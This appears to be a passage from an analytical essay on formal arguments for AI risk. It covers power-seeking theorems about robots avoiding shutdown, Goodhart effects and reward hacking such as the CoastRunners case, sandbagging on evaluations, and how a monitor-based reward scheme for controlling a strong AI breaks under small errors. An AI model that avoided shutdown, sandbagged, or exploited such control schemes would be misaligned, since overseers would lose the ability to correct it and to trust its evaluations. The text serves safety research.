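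The paper measures the power of a state by how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. It gives a counterexample to the claim that optimal agents seek power in this sense. A building with the following layout reproduces the counterexample's figures. An agent can enter room 2 or room 3. From room 2 it can stay or move to room 3, and from room 3 it can stay or move to room 4, where it must remain. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient.

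From room 2 the agent can reach the best of three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4. From room 3 it can reach the best of only two, whose reward averages 2/3, so room 2 gives more power. But entering room 2 first is optimal only if it is itself the best of the three, which happens a third of the time; otherwise it is a detour. Greater power alone therefore doesn't make an action likely to be optimal, and the theorems need conditions on how the available options are arranged. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the counterexample.

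These theorems assume that the agent is optimal for some loss in a class that treats outcomes symmetrically. The counting argument still works if the agent is somewhat suboptimal. In the off-switch example, suppose the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An optimal robot stays on 75% of the time. A robot that shuts down whenever its regret for doing so would be at most 0.1 still stays on 65% of the time.

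Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study retargetable decision-makers, which need not be optimal. A change of parameters, such as swapping the rewards of two outcomes, can redirect these procedures from one set of outcomes to another. In one example, the robot picks each of four outcomes with a probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the outcome's reward. One outcome has a reward of 1 and the other three have a reward of 0. The robot shuts down 48% of the time if the reward of 1 is on shutdown and 17% of the time otherwise. Averaged over the four possible placements of that reward, it stays on 75% of the time, like the optimal robot.

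This makes the result more general but also less alarming. A robot that ignores rewards and picks one of the four outcomes at random also stays on 75% of the time, because three of those outcomes require it. That robot isn't power-seeking in a worrying sense. Explaining why an agent would overcome obstacles to staying on still requires assuming that it is optimal, or at least competent.

The arrangements also needn't be equally likely, since a developer who trains a robot to shut down on request doesn't choose rewards at random. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) address this by considering only the goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, and assuming that the agent has learned one of them. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their version comes close to requiring that the agent pursue a loss internally,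 because it assumes a learned goal that carries over to situations that training didn't cover.

Maier and colleagues list the philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), among those who dispute that agents with very different goals must converge on seeking power. In the off-switch example, whether the mathematics applies to real agents depends on which goals are counted. If training fixes the value of shutting down only in the cases it covered, that value could be anything in a new case, and the counting applies. If the agent has learned that complying with shutdown requests is good in general, it ranks shutdown first in the new case too. The theorems don't establish which of these results training produces.

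### Pressure on a flawed measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Maier and colleagues use this law to argue for limiting AI development. Developers can't write down their true goal G, so they train models on a proxy M. Models that score somewhat better on M usually serve G better too, but under strong enough optimization pressure M and G diverge, and nobody can tell in advance at what point.

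They rely on results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), which treat the trained model as a random draw from the models that training might produce. More optimization pressure means keeping a smaller top share of these models, ranked by proxy score M. The effect on the true goal G depends on the discrepancy ξ = M − G. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, a very high score usually belongs to a very good model, and more pressure helps. If extreme values of ξ are more common, the highest scores mostly belong to models whose scores are inflated, and more pressure either doesn't help or lowers G, in some cases without limit.

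Suppose G follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is accurate for 99.9% of models, but the other 0.1% have a flaw that adds 10 to their proxy score without affecting G.

| Share of models kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | about 0 |

More selection pressure helps until all the selected models are flawed. If the flaw also lowered performance on the real task by 5 points, the last figure would be about −5.

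Maier and colleagues' first premise, that training never reaches the optimum of its objective, is consistent with their conclusion that strong optimisation will lead to disaster. The Goodhart results require a high score, not the highest possible one. In the game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. This defeated its developers' purpose whether or not the circling was optimal.

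The first premise supports the conclusion less than the paper suggests. Of the three sources of excess loss, estimation error adds to the discrepancy because it makes the training objective differ from the real one. But approximation error and optimisation error limit how high a model can score, which limits the pressure. Maier and colleagues even recommend both as remedies, in the form of restricting what the model can represent or stopping training early.

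Maier and colleagues' step from Goodhart's law to loss of control has a similar problem. They argue that developers can't reliably train a model not to seek power, partly because training never satisfies its objective exactly. But if training is too imprecise to guarantee good behaviour, it is also too imprecise to guarantee the power-seeking that would be optimal for a flawed objective. They need to show that training errs more often towards power-seeking than away from it. They answer that resisting control raises performance and that training favours whatever raises performance. That is a claim about which behaviours training reaches, and the fact that training is inexact doesn't support it.

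The formal results also differ in what is optimised. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot changes the world, and the theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute. In the Goodhart results, training selects among models, and the proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. A selected model with an inflated score may be useless without being dangerous. The argument for danger also needs the assumption that the model itself steers the world toward something, which is close to the claim of internal pursuit.

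Maier and colleagues consider the harmful regime a plausible default because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy doesn't constrain. They acknowledge that this is a judgement about unknown distributions. Developers don't have to know the breaking point in advance if they can notice when they pass it. In the preference-tuning experiments, researchers saw the win rate start to fall while ranking accuracy kept rising. This approach works only if there is an independent measure of quality and passing the point does no permanent damage. Maier and colleagues' case for a limit is therefore strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm before anyone measured it.

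### Rewards for an agent with unknown preferences

Economists design auctions and contracts without knowing how brains work, by assuming that people choose what is best for them under the rules. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), by Bergemann and colleagues, applies this approach to AI agents. The designer doesn't know what the agent wants or everything it can do. She first commits to a scheme of rewards and permissions. The agent then reports on itself, for instance through its performance on an evaluation, and acts. A scheme is incentive compatible if the agent does best by reporting honestly and acting obediently.

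Bergemann and colleagues offer several ways to understand an AI's preferences, which may be whatever training has reinforced or merely a compact description of stable choices. The second reading requires only that the agent be optimal for some loss. But the AI's designer predicts its behaviour by adding her reward to the agent's own payoff, so that payoff must stay the same when she changes the reward. The losses that Yamin and colleagues fitted to medical decisions failed a similar requirement, because they changed when the prompt included a probability.

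One of the paper's examples lets us calculate what happens when the agent doesn't quite choose its best option. The right action θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the human's loss from an action a is (a − θ)². A strong AI sees θ but has a bias b, so it prefers θ + b. A weaker AI, the monitor, sees b but not θ, and has its own bias w. Let b be 0.3 and w be 0.1.

If the human ignores both systems and always chooses 0.5, her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the strong AI act freely, its bias makes her loss 0.09. If she lets the monitor set the strong AI's reward, the monitor adds −2(b − w)a to it. The strong AI then chooses θ + w, and her loss falls to 0.01.

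The paper then constructs a menu of rewards that removes the loss, even if the human knows only a limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the strong AI's bias, and the menu cancels the reported amount. The strong AI may choose any action from 0 to 1, or one of two extreme actions, which are 1.8 and −0.8 in the paper's illustration. If the monitor misreports, the strong AI sometimes takes an extreme action. The monitor loses more from this than it could gain by steering the strong AI toward its own preference, so it reports honestly, and the strong AI chooses exactly θ.

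The guarantee depends on the strong AI choosing precisely. After an honest report, it is indifferent between the right action and an extreme one when θ is exactly 0 or 1, and almost indifferent nearby. Taking the action 1.8 when θ is 1 − x reduces its payoff by only

$$x^2+1.6x .$$

At θ = 0.99, this mistake increases the strong AI's loss by 0.016 and the human's by 0.66. The next table shows the human's average loss when the strong AI always chooses its best option, and the highest it could be when the strong AI's average regret is 0.01. The monitor still makes no mistakes.

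| Arrangement | Exact best response | Average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Strong AI acts freely | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Monitor sets the reward | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Menu with extreme actions | 0 | 0.110 |

The menu is the best of the four arrangements when choices are exact, but small mistakes in the wrong places can make it worse than ignoring both AI systems. Even if the average regret falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the loss can still be about 0.01. These are worst cases, and mistakes spread evenly over all values of θ would do much less damage. But the scheme is robust only to the monitor's bias, not to errors by the strong AI or to the monitor's mistakes in judging it. If the monitor honestly misjudges the strong AI's bias as 0.25, the human's loss rises from zero to about 0.036.

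Permissions are more reliable than rewards when software enforces them, because the agent can't take a blocked action, however badly it chooses. The paper's model represents a prohibited action as one with a reward of minus infinity. If training implements the prohibition only as a large penalty, whether the agent avoids the action depends on how well training worked.

An agent that fails to choose its best option can also make the designer's task easier. Bergemann and colleagues study sandbagging, in which a capable agent pretends to be less capable on an evaluation to get more favourable permissions. They find that when models choose their scores strategically and more capable models are also more biased, evaluations are useless to the designer and she should offer every model the same permissions. A model that instead does its best on every test reveals its capability, and the designer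 could use the result to set tighter limits for the models she trusts least.

### How much optimality each argument needs

The power-seeking argument takes up three rows because its versions rest on different claims.

| Argument | Claim it needs | Effect of near-optimality |
|---|---|---|
| An incomplete objective ruins what it omits | Optimal for the training loss, compared with all feasible states of the world | Harm remains if the proxy passes a threshold, which may be close to the maximum or far below it |
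| Unexploitable agents have goals | Optimal for some loss that depends only on certain outcomes | Holds approximately, but only with the restriction on outcomes |
| Optimal policies seek power | Optimal for some loss, in a class that treats outcomes symmetrically | The tendency weakens gradually |
| Retargetable decision-makers seek power | None of the three | No effect, but the result also covers harmless random agents |
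| Trained agents avoid shutdown | Close to internal pursuit of a learned goal | Depends on how competently the agent pursues that goal in new situations |
| Pressure on a flawed proxy does harm | High scores on the training loss, plus internal pursuit for the step to loss of control | Harm needs no optimum, but a large enough shortfall prevents it |
| Well-designed rewards control an AI | Optimal for some stable payoff plus the designer's reward | Enforced permissions still hold, but guarantees based on rewards can fail badly |
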